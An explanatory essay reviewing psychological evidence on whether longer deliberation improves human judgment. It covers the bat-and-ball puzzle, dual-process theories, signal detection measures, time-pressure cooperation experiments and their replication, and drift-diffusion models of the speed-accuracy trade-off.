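# Does longer deliberation improve human judgment? The evidence from psychology

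## What deliberation is and what it is supposed to do

In the psychology of judgment, deliberation is slow, effortful thinking about a question, whether or not it changes the answer. Intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly and with little effort. Psychologists have studied how the two interact since the 1960s, largely with small puzzles on which quick and careful answers differ. Their results bear on the assumption, which most people make without noticing, that a judgment reached after more thought is a better one.

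In the best-known puzzle, people have to work out the price of a ball. They know only that a bat and the ball together cost $1.10 and that the bat is $1 more expensive. The answer that comes to nearly everyone's mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2003) wrote that 10 cents is appealing because $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right price for a ball. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got the puzzle wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan.

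Those figures came from Shane Frederick, who combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem is short and has a tempting wrong answer. One of the added problems asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes (5 minutes, though 100 is tempting). The other asks on what day a patch of lily pads covered half of a lake, if the patch doubles in size daily and covers the whole lake on day 48 (day 47, though 24 is tempting). *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) reported results from 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third solved none of the problems and 17% solved all three. Even at MIT, fewer than half solved all three.

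Several details in Frederick's data make longer thought look like the obvious remedy. On the answer sheets, he found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer and expected some people to choose it. People did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately with those numbers, so people have to work one out. People's respect for careful thinkers also makes longer thought look useful. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* describes experiments in which participants preferred to bet their money on a deliberative thinker.

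### Time, effort and what a person does with them

The advice to "think about it for longer" is vague because it can mean letting time pass before answering, working harder, or doing something specific, such as checking the arithmetic. A student who looks out of the window for a minute and then writes "10 cents" has let time pass but made no effort. Another who uses the minute to compose an argument for 10 cents has made an effort but is no closer to the correct answer of 5 cents.

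Kahneman took effort to be the most useful mark of deliberation. A person's capacity for mental effort is limited, so two effortful tasks interfere with each other, while an effortless task can be done alongside almost any other. How well a driver can keep up a conversation is a fair measure of how much attention the driving takes. Psychologists apply the same logic in the laboratory by giving people a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, and seeing whether their judgment gets worse. Kahneman thought it safe to predict that more people would get the bat-and-ball problem wrong if they had to keep a list of words in mind while solving it.

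Speed is a less reliable sign of deliberation. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys (2023) points out that no theory gives a number of seconds after which a person must have been deliberating. Speed also depends on practice. An adult knows at once that 3 times 10 is 30, while an eight-year-old may have to add 10 and 10 and 10, so whether the answer counts as intuitive depends on how the person reached it.

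Delay may also improve judgment by itself. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, which reinterprets earlier experiments on decision making, links deliberation to delay. On this account, the answer that first dominates a person's mind fades if the person doesn't act on it, and stopping to deliberate gives it time to fade. De Neys treats this as an open possibility. If it is right, people need effort only to hold back the first answer, which then fades with time. Better answers after an extra minute would therefore not prove that reasoning during that minute had improved them.

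### The standard dual-process account

A dual-process account explains judgment by how intuition and deliberation interact. The standard version owes most to Kahneman and to the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich. In this version, intuition always comes first. A problem brings an intuitive answer to mind, and the person keeps it unless they deliberate and replace it. Deliberating takes effort, which people avoid, so most stop at the first answer. Writers in this tradition often call intuition System 1 and deliberation System 2, which Stanovich and Richard West proposed as neutral terms.

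De Neys illustrates the account with a choice between two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red. The large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A person draws one marble from the tray they choose and wins a prize if it is red. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, yet people often pick the large tray because it has more red marbles. To choose well, they must compare proportions. On the standard account, that comparison takes deliberation, which only people with enough mental capacity and motivation will carry through.

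Kahneman's version adds that people monitor their own intuitions, but only laxly. His example is an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a person working for the researchers tried to cut in line at a copying machine. People refused when given no reason but mostly gave way when given one, even if it was only that the person wanted to make copies. On why the monitoring is so lax, *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), a blog essay, quotes Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* on how unpleasant people find mental effort. But doubt is also unpleasant, and researchers covered in PsyPost's *Why thinking hard feels bad* propose that people deliberate largely to escape it. On this view, someone who answers "10 cents" without feeling doubt lacks the main reason to deliberate.

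The account allows that intuition is often right. Nobody needs to deliberate over 2 + 2, and Kahneman cites the experienced nurse who notices subtle signs of approaching heart failure. The account applies to cases of conflict, where the answer that first comes to mind differs from the one that logic or arithmetic supports. It predicts that in these cases people who answer correctly should take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and that fewer people should answer correctly under time pressure or mental load. Early studies supported both predictions, but later experiments have found that people who end up with the right answer often had it from the start.

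There is also a puzzle inside the theory, which De Neys presses hard. If people deliberate because their intuition conflicts with the careful answer, they must already have the careful answer, and then they have no need to deliberate. His way out is to suppose that both answers can come to mind intuitively, with different strengths. He writes the resulting uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

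where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. When *U* rises above some threshold the person starts to deliberate, and when it falls below the threshold the person stops. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threshold is 0.7. Someone for whom "10 cents" has strength 0.9 and "5 cents" has strength 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.4 and simply answers. Someone with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.9 and starts to think. Thinking then changes the strengths, for instance by suppressing one of the answers, until the gap between them is wide enough.

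De Neys offers this as a working model and says the formula is probably too simple. For example, it treats two weak intuitions of equal strength exactly like two strong ones. The formula does not take into account which answer is correct. In this model, people start deliberating when they are torn between answers and stop when they no longer are, even if they have convinced themselves of the wrong answer, 10 cents.

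### One kind of thinking or two

Psychologists disagree about whether intuition and deliberation are separate processes. Dual-process theorists have traditionally said that they differ in kind. Single-process theorists say that they differ in degree, and that a person uses the same process throughout but puts more effort into some questions than others. Even Kahneman, who is widely associated with the two systems, wrote that the ease with which thoughts come to mind varies along a continuum, and that some effortful operations take more effort than others.

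Some recent work favours the single-process side. Forst and colleagues (2025) found that one model of decision making fitted most people's choices, whether they were deciding intuitively or deliberately. This counts against the view that people switch to a different procedure when they deliberate, but it is not decisive, because a flexible enough model may fit the output of two procedures. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep the distinction between intuitive and deliberate processes. They would treat a reasoning problem as a decision in which a person weighs several cues, and explain the results with existing models of such decisions.

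De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, concluded that data could not settle the decades-long dispute over whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and that the answer mattered little. Properties such as speed and effort come in degrees, so however large a difference researchers measure, one side can call it a large difference of degree and the other a difference of kind.

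The philosopher Aliya Dewey agrees that the debate is hopeless in that form but thinks it can be saved. In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, she proposes asking whether people's thinking carries out one broad type of algorithm or two, where an algorithm is a definite procedure for getting from information to an answer. She suggests dividing the types at the moment when a person detects a conflict and brings in extra mental resources. If that happens all at once, it separates the procedures that run before it from those that run after, and researchers can check whether the two groups differ in interesting ways, perhaps in how much mental effort they take. If people bring in resources gradually, there is no such dividing line. Dewey puts the burden of proof on dual-process theorists because they want to add a category, and she suspects that settling the matter will take evidence from neuroscience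 as well as from behaviour.

For the question of whether deliberation improves judgment, De Neys seems to be right that the choice between single- and dual-process theories matters less than the heated debate suggests. Single-process theorists also accept that people think harder about some questions than about others. Under either theory, whether the extra thinking helps has to be tested.

### Four jobs that deliberation does

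In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, De Neys (2025) argues that deliberation serves several purposes and lists four: response control, response generation, response justification, and regulation.

Control means holding back an answer that has already come to mind. In the bat-and-ball problem, it is what keeps a person from writing down 10 cents. Generation means producing an answer that did not come to mind on its own, usually by following steps. De Neys gives the example of 220 × 30, where a person multiplies 22 by 3 to get 66, then adds back the two zeros to get 6,600. This takes effort because the person has to remember the result of each step while doing the next.

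Frederick thought that solving the bat-and-ball problem depended almost entirely on control, meaning catching the mistaken answer of 10 cents, because almost everyone who avoided that answer went on to give the right one. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* disputes this, arguing that the test's items also require numerical ability. A low score may therefore come from a failure to check, weak arithmetic, or both. These causes need different remedies, since telling people to stop and check is of little use to those who cannot do the arithmetic.

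Justification means finding explicit reasons for an answer, and it can be useful even when the answer stays the same. De Neys describes experiments in which he and Bence Bago asked people to explain their answers to reasoning problems. Those who gave a correct answer at once often struggled to say why it was correct, while those who gave a correct answer after reflection usually could. Beauvais (2024) compared correct answers given with and without a time limit, and let people take as long as they liked to explain them. In two of three tasks, sound explanations were more common for the answers given without a time limit. But people can just as well look for reasons to support a wrong answer, or to choose between options when neither is wrong. De Neys imagines a diner who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally, notices that this week's cupcake has blueberries in it, and takes the cupcake because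 blueberries are healthy. The diner now has a reason for choosing the cupcake, but it is hard to say that the choice is any better for it.

Regulation is the broadest item on the list. It can be read as including decisions about thinking itself, such as how much effort a question deserves and when to leave it. Someone stuck on a problem may reasonably decide that another task is more pressing. Any benefit of that decision will appear in the other task, so an experimenter who scores only the abandoned problem will record a failure.

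The question of whether deliberation helps therefore has no single answer. Evidence that people seldom change their minds on reflection would count against deliberation as a means of control, but it could still help them explain themselves. And if people gave better reasons after deliberating, that would not show that their judgments had improved.

Developers of AI systems face the same uncertainty when they train these systems partly on preference data, which are people's judgments of which AI output is better. They have to decide whether to use a person's quick judgment or the one that person would give after thinking it over. Considered judgments cost more to collect, and whether they are worth the money depends on which of these functions extra thinking serves when people compare two outputs.

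## How experiments measure whether a judgment got better

To test whether extra thinking improved a judgment, researchers need a standard of quality that does not depend on how long anyone thought. In the bat-and-ball problem, they can check the price of the ball with arithmetic. They have no comparable way to check a choice of which apartment to rent, so they have tried several substitutes. They also need a fair comparison between people who thought for longer and people who did not, which has been at least as difficult.

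### Yardsticks of quality

The most convincing way to measure improvement is to use problems with a known right answer. If more people solve a problem after deliberating, they have become better at it, whatever anyone's preferences. But as De Neys notes, researchers designed the classic puzzles to bring a wrong answer to mind. In his marble example, people trying to draw a red marble go wrong by picking the tray with more red marbles. If both trays held the same number of white marbles, the same habit would lead them to the right tray every time, and deliberation could not improve their choice. Gains on trick questions are real, but they don't show how often deliberation helps in daily life, where nobody has picked the questions to mislead.

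When the right answer depends on what a person wants, researchers can check for consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea is inconsistent whatever their tastes, though this does not show which preference they should give up. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, applied a similar test to gambles, where the right choice depends on how much a person minds risk. Each of their 379 participants chose between lotteries in two similar sets, one with plenty of time and one with a limit 20% below the median time in pilot sessions. The researchers then checked whether people kept to their own strategy when time was short. Because this test takes the unhurried strategy as the standard, it can show that hurry disrupts people but not that the unhurried strategy was any good. People can also be consistently wrong,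 as when someone answers "10 cents" every time they see the bat-and-ball problem.

Experiments on choosing cars and apartments often build a right answer into the options. Researchers might describe one car with nine good features out of twelve and another with six, and count the first as the better choice. This lets them score a choice that otherwise has no right answer, but only by treating every feature as equally important. A buyer with four children may sensibly choose the car with six good features if one of them is a third row of seats. A lower score after deliberation could therefore mean that people became confused or that they worked out what mattered to them.

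Researchers can also compare people's judgments with those of experts, as in an experiment on strawberry jam. The comparison makes sense when the experts know something that other people don't, such as what a tumour looks like on an X-ray. It makes less sense for jam, because someone who likes the jam that experts rank last has not made a mistake in buying it.

For a purchase, the buyer's satisfaction some weeks later seems a more relevant measure. But the buyer can't report how they would have felt about the options they didn't choose, and someone who spent a month choosing a sofa may be reluctant to admit that it is uncomfortable. One person's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they chose well. Average satisfaction is more informative if researchers decide at random who deliberates, because they can then compare two similar groups. Even then, the people who deliberated may be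 more reluctant to complain.

The last common measure is stability over time. Researchers ask people the same question again after a few weeks and check whether they give the same answer. If the question is factual and the facts haven't changed, a person who gives two different answers must have been wrong at least once. But people can hold a mistaken belief for life, and they may repeat their first answer only because they remember it. A changed answer also doesn't count against someone who has learned something in the meantime.

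A judgment can improve by one of these measures and get worse by another. A shopper who deliberates may choose the car with more good features but enjoy it less. So the claim that deliberation improved people's choices is incomplete unless researchers say what they counted as improvement.

### Discrimination and response bias

Even when every question has a right answer, counting correct answers can mislead. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill*, a 2026 study of news consumption, gives the example of one person who believes every statement and another who disbelieves every statement. If half of the statements are true, both get the same score, 50%. Researchers therefore separate discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from response bias, a general tendency to give one answer whatever the item.

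Signal detection theory provides a measure of each. Applied to news headlines, the theory assumes that every headline gives a person some feeling of plausibility. The feeling varies from headline to headline but is stronger on average for true ones. The person answers "true" whenever the feeling is stronger than some cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

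*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

Hits are the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and false alarms are the share of false headlines that the person calls true. The function *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so *z* is 0 for 50%, 0.524 for 70% and −0.524 for 30%. The first measure, *d′*, is the distance between the average plausibility of true headlines and that of false ones, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. The second, *c*, is the distance of the person's cut-off from the neutral point halfway between those averages. A negative *c* means the person leans towards answering "true", and a positive *c* means the person leans towards "false".

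Suppose people at first call 70% of true headlines true and 40% of false ones. The *z* values for these rates are 0.524 and −0.253, so *d′* is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and *c* is −½(0.524 − 0.253), or about −0.14. After thinking again, they still call 70% of true headlines true, but only 30% of false ones. The table compares this change with another that lowers belief in false headlines by the same amount.

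| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Correct answers, if half are true | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After thinking: better discrimination | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After thinking: more scepticism only | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

If people had only become more sceptical, they would also have believed fewer true headlines, 60% instead of 70%. A researcher who tested only false headlines would see the same 10-point drop in both cases and might report an improvement in both. In the case where people did get better at telling the headlines apart, *c* also moves, from −0.14 to 0, so they have lost a slight tendency to answer "true" as well.

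A change in response bias can still help or hurt, depending on how common true items are and how serious each kind of mistake is. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, the sceptics in the table are as accurate as before. In a news feed where nine headlines out of ten are true, their accuracy would fall from 69% to 61%. In a courtroom, a bias against convicting may be what the law requires. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict without changing how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

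Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, applied these ideas in a study of 760 Americans. Each participant judged 16 true and 16 false headlines, either with no time limit or within 6 seconds, slightly less than the median time of 6.9 seconds in a pilot study. People got 72.7% right without the limit and 69.6% with it. Discrimination, estimated with a statistical model closely related to the formulas above, was 1.44 without the limit and 1.17 with it. Both groups leaned towards answering "false" to nearly the same degree. The extra time therefore helped people tell true headlines from false ones rather than just making them more suspicious, although the gain of three percentage points was modest.

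The formulas assume that plausibility follows a normal curve with the same spread for true and false headlines. If it doesn't, *d′* can change when only response bias has changed. Researchers can't check this assumption from yes-or-no answers alone, so they need people to rate each item on a scale. Extreme scores also cause a practical problem. Someone who rejects all 16 false headlines has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which *z* is minus infinity. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of true and false items, which turns 0 out of 16 into 0.5 out of 17, or about 3%.

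For political headlines, *c* can also fail to reflect a bias that depends on the content. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore measure a third quantity, the tendency to accept what fits one's own views. A partisan might believe every headline that favours their party and reject every headline that favours the other. If the true headlines are split evenly between the parties, and so are the false ones, the partisan believes half of each. Both *d′* and *c* are then 0, so a researcher who looked only at *c* would conclude that the partisan had no bias.

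### Taking longer and having to wait

The easiest way to study longer thought is to time people and check whether the slower ones do better. Part of the early evidence for the standard dual-process account came from such comparisons. But people may take longer because they are careful by temperament, read slowly, or find the question hard, so these comparisons alone can't show whether the extra time affected their answers. If slower people do better on the bat-and-ball problem, the extra time may have helped them, or careful people may both take their time and be good at arithmetic. On a general-knowledge quiz, the slower answers may be worse because people hesitate over questions they can't answer, even if thinking longer does no harm.

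Response times are a poor guide to whether a choice was intuitive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) point out that they also depend on how easily a person can tell the options apart. Someone who strongly prefers either keeping money or sharing it may choose quickly, while someone who is almost indifferent may take a long time, whichever they choose.

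The standard solution is to randomly assign people to answer quickly or to wait. The waiting group gets a forced delay, a set time that must pass before they can answer. Careful people, slow readers and good mathematicians are then about equally common in both groups, so a reliable difference between the groups' answers must come from the instructions. Random assignment alone does not show which instructions get people to reflect.

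Random assignment makes groups comparable only if everyone stays in the analysis. Many people miss tight deadlines, and dropping them on the grounds that they never received the treatment removes a particular sort of person from one group but not from the other. Kocher and colleagues had also observed their participants choosing with plenty of time, and those who missed the deadline had a different style of choosing even then. People who did well on tests of reasoning and were confident of coping with difficulties were less likely to miss it.

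Excluding people who break the time limit can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. In a made-up example, researchers assign 100 people to a hurried group and 100 to a delayed group, and ask each how much of some money they will give away. In both groups, 50 people decide quickly and give 60%, while 50 decide slowly and give 40%. The instructions don't change how much anyone gives, so both groups give 50% on average. If the researchers then exclude everyone who broke the time limit, they lose the slow half of the hurried group, and the average of those who remain is 60%. They lose nobody from the delayed group, because quick deciders can simply wait, so its average stays at 50%. Time pressure now appears to have raised giving by 10 percentage points.

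Sultan and colleagues largely avoided this problem. Participants lost a small bonus for each late answer, and only 2% of the hurried judgments were late. The problem was worse in a well-known series of experiments on cooperation.

### The cooperation experiments

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published experiments on whether people cooperate more when they decide intuitively. They suggested that people might do so out of habit, because cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and remember how they were treated. In their account, people realize only when they reflect that cooperating costs them money in a one-off game with anonymous strangers.

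In the game, each of four players gets $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. A player who puts in $1 gets only 50 cents back, but the group as a whole gains $1. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the other three give theirs, that player ends up with $10 and the others with $6 each. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding.

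Rand and his co-authors found that people under time pressure gave more, but they analysed only the players who had kept to the time limits. About half of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeated one of the experiments with 3,596 participants, mostly students, using a procedure that Rand had helped to design. There, 65.9% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the delayed group answered too soon. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure, in percentage points of the money they had.

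| | Everyone included | Only those who kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.31 |
| 21-laboratory replication | −0.37 | 10.37 |

When all participants were included, the replication found almost no effect (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). The original estimate of 8.6 was also compatible with no effect, since its interval ran from −1.84 to 19.00. With all participants included, the difference was statistically significant only when Rand and his co-authors pooled two experiments.

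The Copenhagen results show how the selection worked. The 107 hurried students gave 53.5% of their money on average, while the delayed students gave 61%. But the 42 hurried students who met the deadline gave 73.3%, so the 65 who missed it must have given about 41%. When those 65 and the few delayed students who answered too soon are left out, the hurried group gave 13.3 percentage points more than the delayed group, rather than 7.5 points less.

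Including everyone can also hide a real effect. If nobody obeyed the deadline, the two groups would behave alike even if real hurry had a large effect. Two-thirds of the hurried group were late, so this is a fair worry, but the instructions did speed people up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the delayed group between 22 and 34. Bouwmeester and colleagues add that a real effect on the people who met the deadline could vanish from the overall average only if hurry had the opposite effect on the latecomers, making them deliberate even more than the people who were told to wait. That is hard to believe, because the latecomers in Copenhagen took about 17 seconds on average and the delayed students 27.

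One experiment, even a large one, does not settle whether intuition promotes cooperation. Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, pooled 91 experiments that used time pressure, mental load and other methods. When participants who broke the experiments' rules were included, people cooperated 3.1 percentage points more in the conditions that favoured intuition. The effect was larger in experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion. Without those experiments, it fell to 1.6 points but remained statistically significant. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments and found an effect of 2.19 points. When they left out six experiments that told people to put emotion before reason, the effect fell to 1 point and was not significant. They suspect that people interpreted the advice to follow their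 hearts as a request to be nice.

Rand has argued that poor compliance hides a larger effect. If so, experiments in which more people followed the instructions should have found larger effects, but Kvarven and colleagues saw no clear sign of that. The two analyses differ more in statistical significance than in effect size, and in both the effect is tiny once experiments that used appeals to emotion are excluded. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect.

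Even a large effect would have shown only that behaviour changed, not that decisions got better or worse, because the game has no right answer. A player who gives $1 less after deliberating earns 50 cents more, while the group as a whole earns $1 less. Whether that is a better decision depends on how much the player should care about three strangers, which an experiment can't determine. The questions that tested whether people understood the game did have right answers, and more than a third of the participants in the replication got at least one wrong. If extra time helped some of them see that contributing would cost them money, their understanding improved, however much they then gave.

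## Why more time can help, stop helping or hurt

Extra time helps on some problems and hurts on others, and psychologists can explain both with the drift-diffusion model. In this mathematical model, a person choosing between two options gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. Statisticians devised the model's forerunner during the Second World War to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Psychologists later found that the same mathematics described how quickly and accurately people make simple decisions.

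In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen and judges whether they are drifting left or right. Many of the dots move at random, so a single glimpse is unreliable. According to the model, the person keeps a running total, adding to it for hints of rightward movement and subtracting for hints of leftward movement. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold on either side.

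### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

The model needs three numbers. The drift rate, *v*, is how much evidence for the correct answer the person gains on average per unit of time. The threshold, *a*, is how far the total must move from its starting point, in either direction, before the person answers. The noise, *s*, is how much the evidence fluctuates from moment to moment. Deliberating more means setting a higher threshold. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas equivalent to these:

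accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*/*s*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With *s* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.4 |

When the total reaches a threshold, the odds that the answer is correct are exp(2*va*/*s*²) to 1, which gives the first formula. With a threshold of 1 and a drift rate of 0.5, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of being correct. The second formula follows from the first. If the total ends at +1 in 73% of decisions and at −1 in 27%, it ends at 0.46 on average, and at a drift rate of 0.5 that takes about 0.9 units of time.

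A higher threshold makes people slower but more accurate, because random fluctuations have more time to cancel out. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. The gains shrink as the threshold rises. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds about 7 percentage points of accuracy per extra unit of time, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 3. People also set different thresholds. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) report in *Diffusion Decision Model* that older adults are slower on many tasks partly because they demand more evidence before answering, even though the evidence they take in is just as good.

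Demanding more evidence can be a mistake even when it raises accuracy. Suppose a quiz pays for each correct answer and has a pause of 2 time units between questions. In 100 time units, a person with an evidence threshold of 1 gets about 25 questions right, while people with thresholds of 2 and 3 get only 17 and 13. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the person with a threshold of 1 earns the most. Bogacz and colleagues prove that this kind of goal always has a best threshold, which depends on the penalty for mistakes and the length of the pauses.

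An experimenter can also make people answer at a set time *T*, whatever their total. Those with a positive total then choose one option and those with a negative total choose the other. With the same drift and noise, accuracy is 69% after 1 unit of time, 84% after 4 and 93% after 9. A fixed answer time is less efficient than letting people stop when they are ready. A threshold of 2 gives 88% accuracy in 3.0 units on average, but making everyone answer at 3.0 units gives only 81%, because people can no longer answer clear cases early and take longer over unclear ones.

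So far, accuracy has kept rising towards 100% with more time. It levels off well below that if people forget evidence as they go along, a possibility that Bogacz and colleagues also analyse. If the running total loses about 40% of its value per unit of time, new evidence eventually only replaces what the person has forgotten, and someone who answers on demand never exceeds 84% accuracy, however long they have.

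### Evidence that points the wrong way

All of these cases assume that the evidence points, on average, towards the right answer. In the choice between two trays of marbles, it points towards the wrong one for someone who compares the numbers of red marbles instead of the proportions. Setting *v* to −0.5 represents such a person. Decision times stay the same, but accuracy falls from 27% at a threshold of 1 to 12% at 2 and 5% at 3.

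Extra time removes noise but magnifies a systematic error. A hasty person gets the right answer by luck about a quarter of the time, and more thought makes this less likely. It may also make the person more confident. Someone who took the evidence to be sound would be 95% confident at a threshold of 3 but right only 5% of the time.

If the evidence favours neither answer, *v* is 0 and accuracy is 50% at every threshold. Decisions also take longest in this case, with mean times of 1, 4 and 9 at the three thresholds. A long decision time can therefore mean that a person is careful or that their evidence is weak.

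Most sets of questions mix good and bad evidence. If *v* is 0.5 on 80% of questions and −0.5 on the rest, average accuracy is 64%, 73% and 77% at thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, and it cannot exceed 80%. If the proportions are reversed, accuracy falls from 36% to 27% and then 23%. A researcher's choice of questions can therefore largely determine whether deliberation looks useful.

### Fast errors and slow errors

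The simplest form of the model predicts that errors and correct answers take the same time on average. Real errors are often slower than correct answers, and sometimes faster.

Slow errors can arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the questions are hard (*v* = 0.5) and half are easy (*v* = 2), and the threshold is 1. People get 73% of the hard ones right in 0.92 units of time, and 98% of the easy ones in 0.48. Nearly all the errors then come from hard questions, so the average error takes 0.90 units and the average correct answer only 0.67. Slow answers are therefore less accurate than fast ones, but it would be a mistake to advise people to hurry, because a higher threshold would improve accuracy on both kinds of question. Simulations in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* confirm that accuracy can fall steadily as response time rises even when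 people never lower their threshold during a decision.

Fast errors can arise when someone happens to start out leaning towards the wrong answer, because they begin close to the threshold for that answer and may cross it almost at once. According to Ratcliff and colleagues, errors tend to be slow when decisions are hard and people are cautious, and fast when decisions are easier and people are hurrying.

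Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, found both patterns among the same 172 students. Students who took longer did better on the marble trays (a correlation of 0.40) but worse on a problem about a die with four red faces and two green ones (−0.33). They had to predict six rolls, for an imaginary $1 per correct prediction. Predicting red every time wins $4 on average, but most students predicted four reds and two greens, which wins $3.33. Corser and colleagues suggest that the die problem is easy for anyone who understands that the rolls are independent, whereas the marble problem also takes some calculation. The die result appeared again in a second study of 376 students. The marble result is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at each student's first choice in which the tray with more red marbles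 was the worse one. The researchers didn't assign students to think for longer, so neither correlation measures the effect of extra time.

The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani object that variation in difficulty or starting point can explain fast or slow errors only after the fact. In *Errors, fast and slow* (2026), they try to predict which will occur before anyone collects data. They assume that each answer comes from either an intuitive process or a deliberative one, selected by chance. The intuitive process is faster and gives its favoured answer more consistently. The deliberative process usually favours the correct answer. Each could be a separate drift-diffusion process, as in Alós-Ferrer's *A dual-process diffusion model* (2018), but the predictions do not depend on that.

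A made-up example shows how the predictions arise. Suppose each process settles half of the questions. The intuitive process takes 1 second and gives its usual answer 90% of the time, while the deliberative one takes 3 seconds and gives the correct answer 80% of the time.

| | Correct answers | Mean time, correct answers | Mean time, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition favours the wrong answer | 45% | 2.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
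| Intuition favours the right answer | 85% | 1.9 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

Most errors are fast when intuition favours the wrong answer, because intuition produces them, but slow when it favours the right answer, because they then come from faulty deliberation.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani checked this against 31 existing experiments with 2,792 participants. One type was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. Reading the word gives the wrong answer when "BLUE" appears in red ink and the right answer when "RED" does. Errors were significantly faster than correct answers in 23 of the 31 tests where the two processes conflicted, and significantly slower in 26 of the 31 where they agreed. Errors were fast, as predicted, on problems modelled on the bat and ball, but people made too few errors on versions without the trap for a conclusive test.

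This is good evidence that slow answers are not generally better or worse than fast ones. In the made-up example, a person who always deliberated would get 80% right on both kinds of question, gaining 35 points where intuition misleads and losing 5 where it doesn't. But the theory can't establish that deliberation improves judgment, because it assumes that deliberation favours the correct answer. Researchers also have to say in advance which process is intuitive. That is easy for the Stroop task but more debatable for other tasks.

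### One model for quick and careful decisions

If deliberating only means raising a threshold, then quick and careful decisions come from the same process with a different setting. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, found that one model fit both kinds of decision, but its mechanism was not a raised threshold. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times. Each time, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. The researchers randomly assigned people either to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible or to reflect and take their time.

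The people who reflected took about two-thirds longer per choice (9.2 seconds instead of 5.6), and 91% of their choices matched the statistically best answer, compared with 87%.

Forst and Glöckner then compared several explanations of how people had combined the experts' predictions. One was a network in which the stocks and the experts' predictions strengthen or weaken one another until they form a consistent picture. The others were step-by-step rules, such as following the most reliable expert who prefers one stock, or adding up the predictions weighted by reliability. The network best explained the choices, response times and confidence of 59% of participants. The instruction to reflect did not detectably move people towards the step-by-step rules. If anything, the network predicted the reflective group's choices better, at 95% against 91%.

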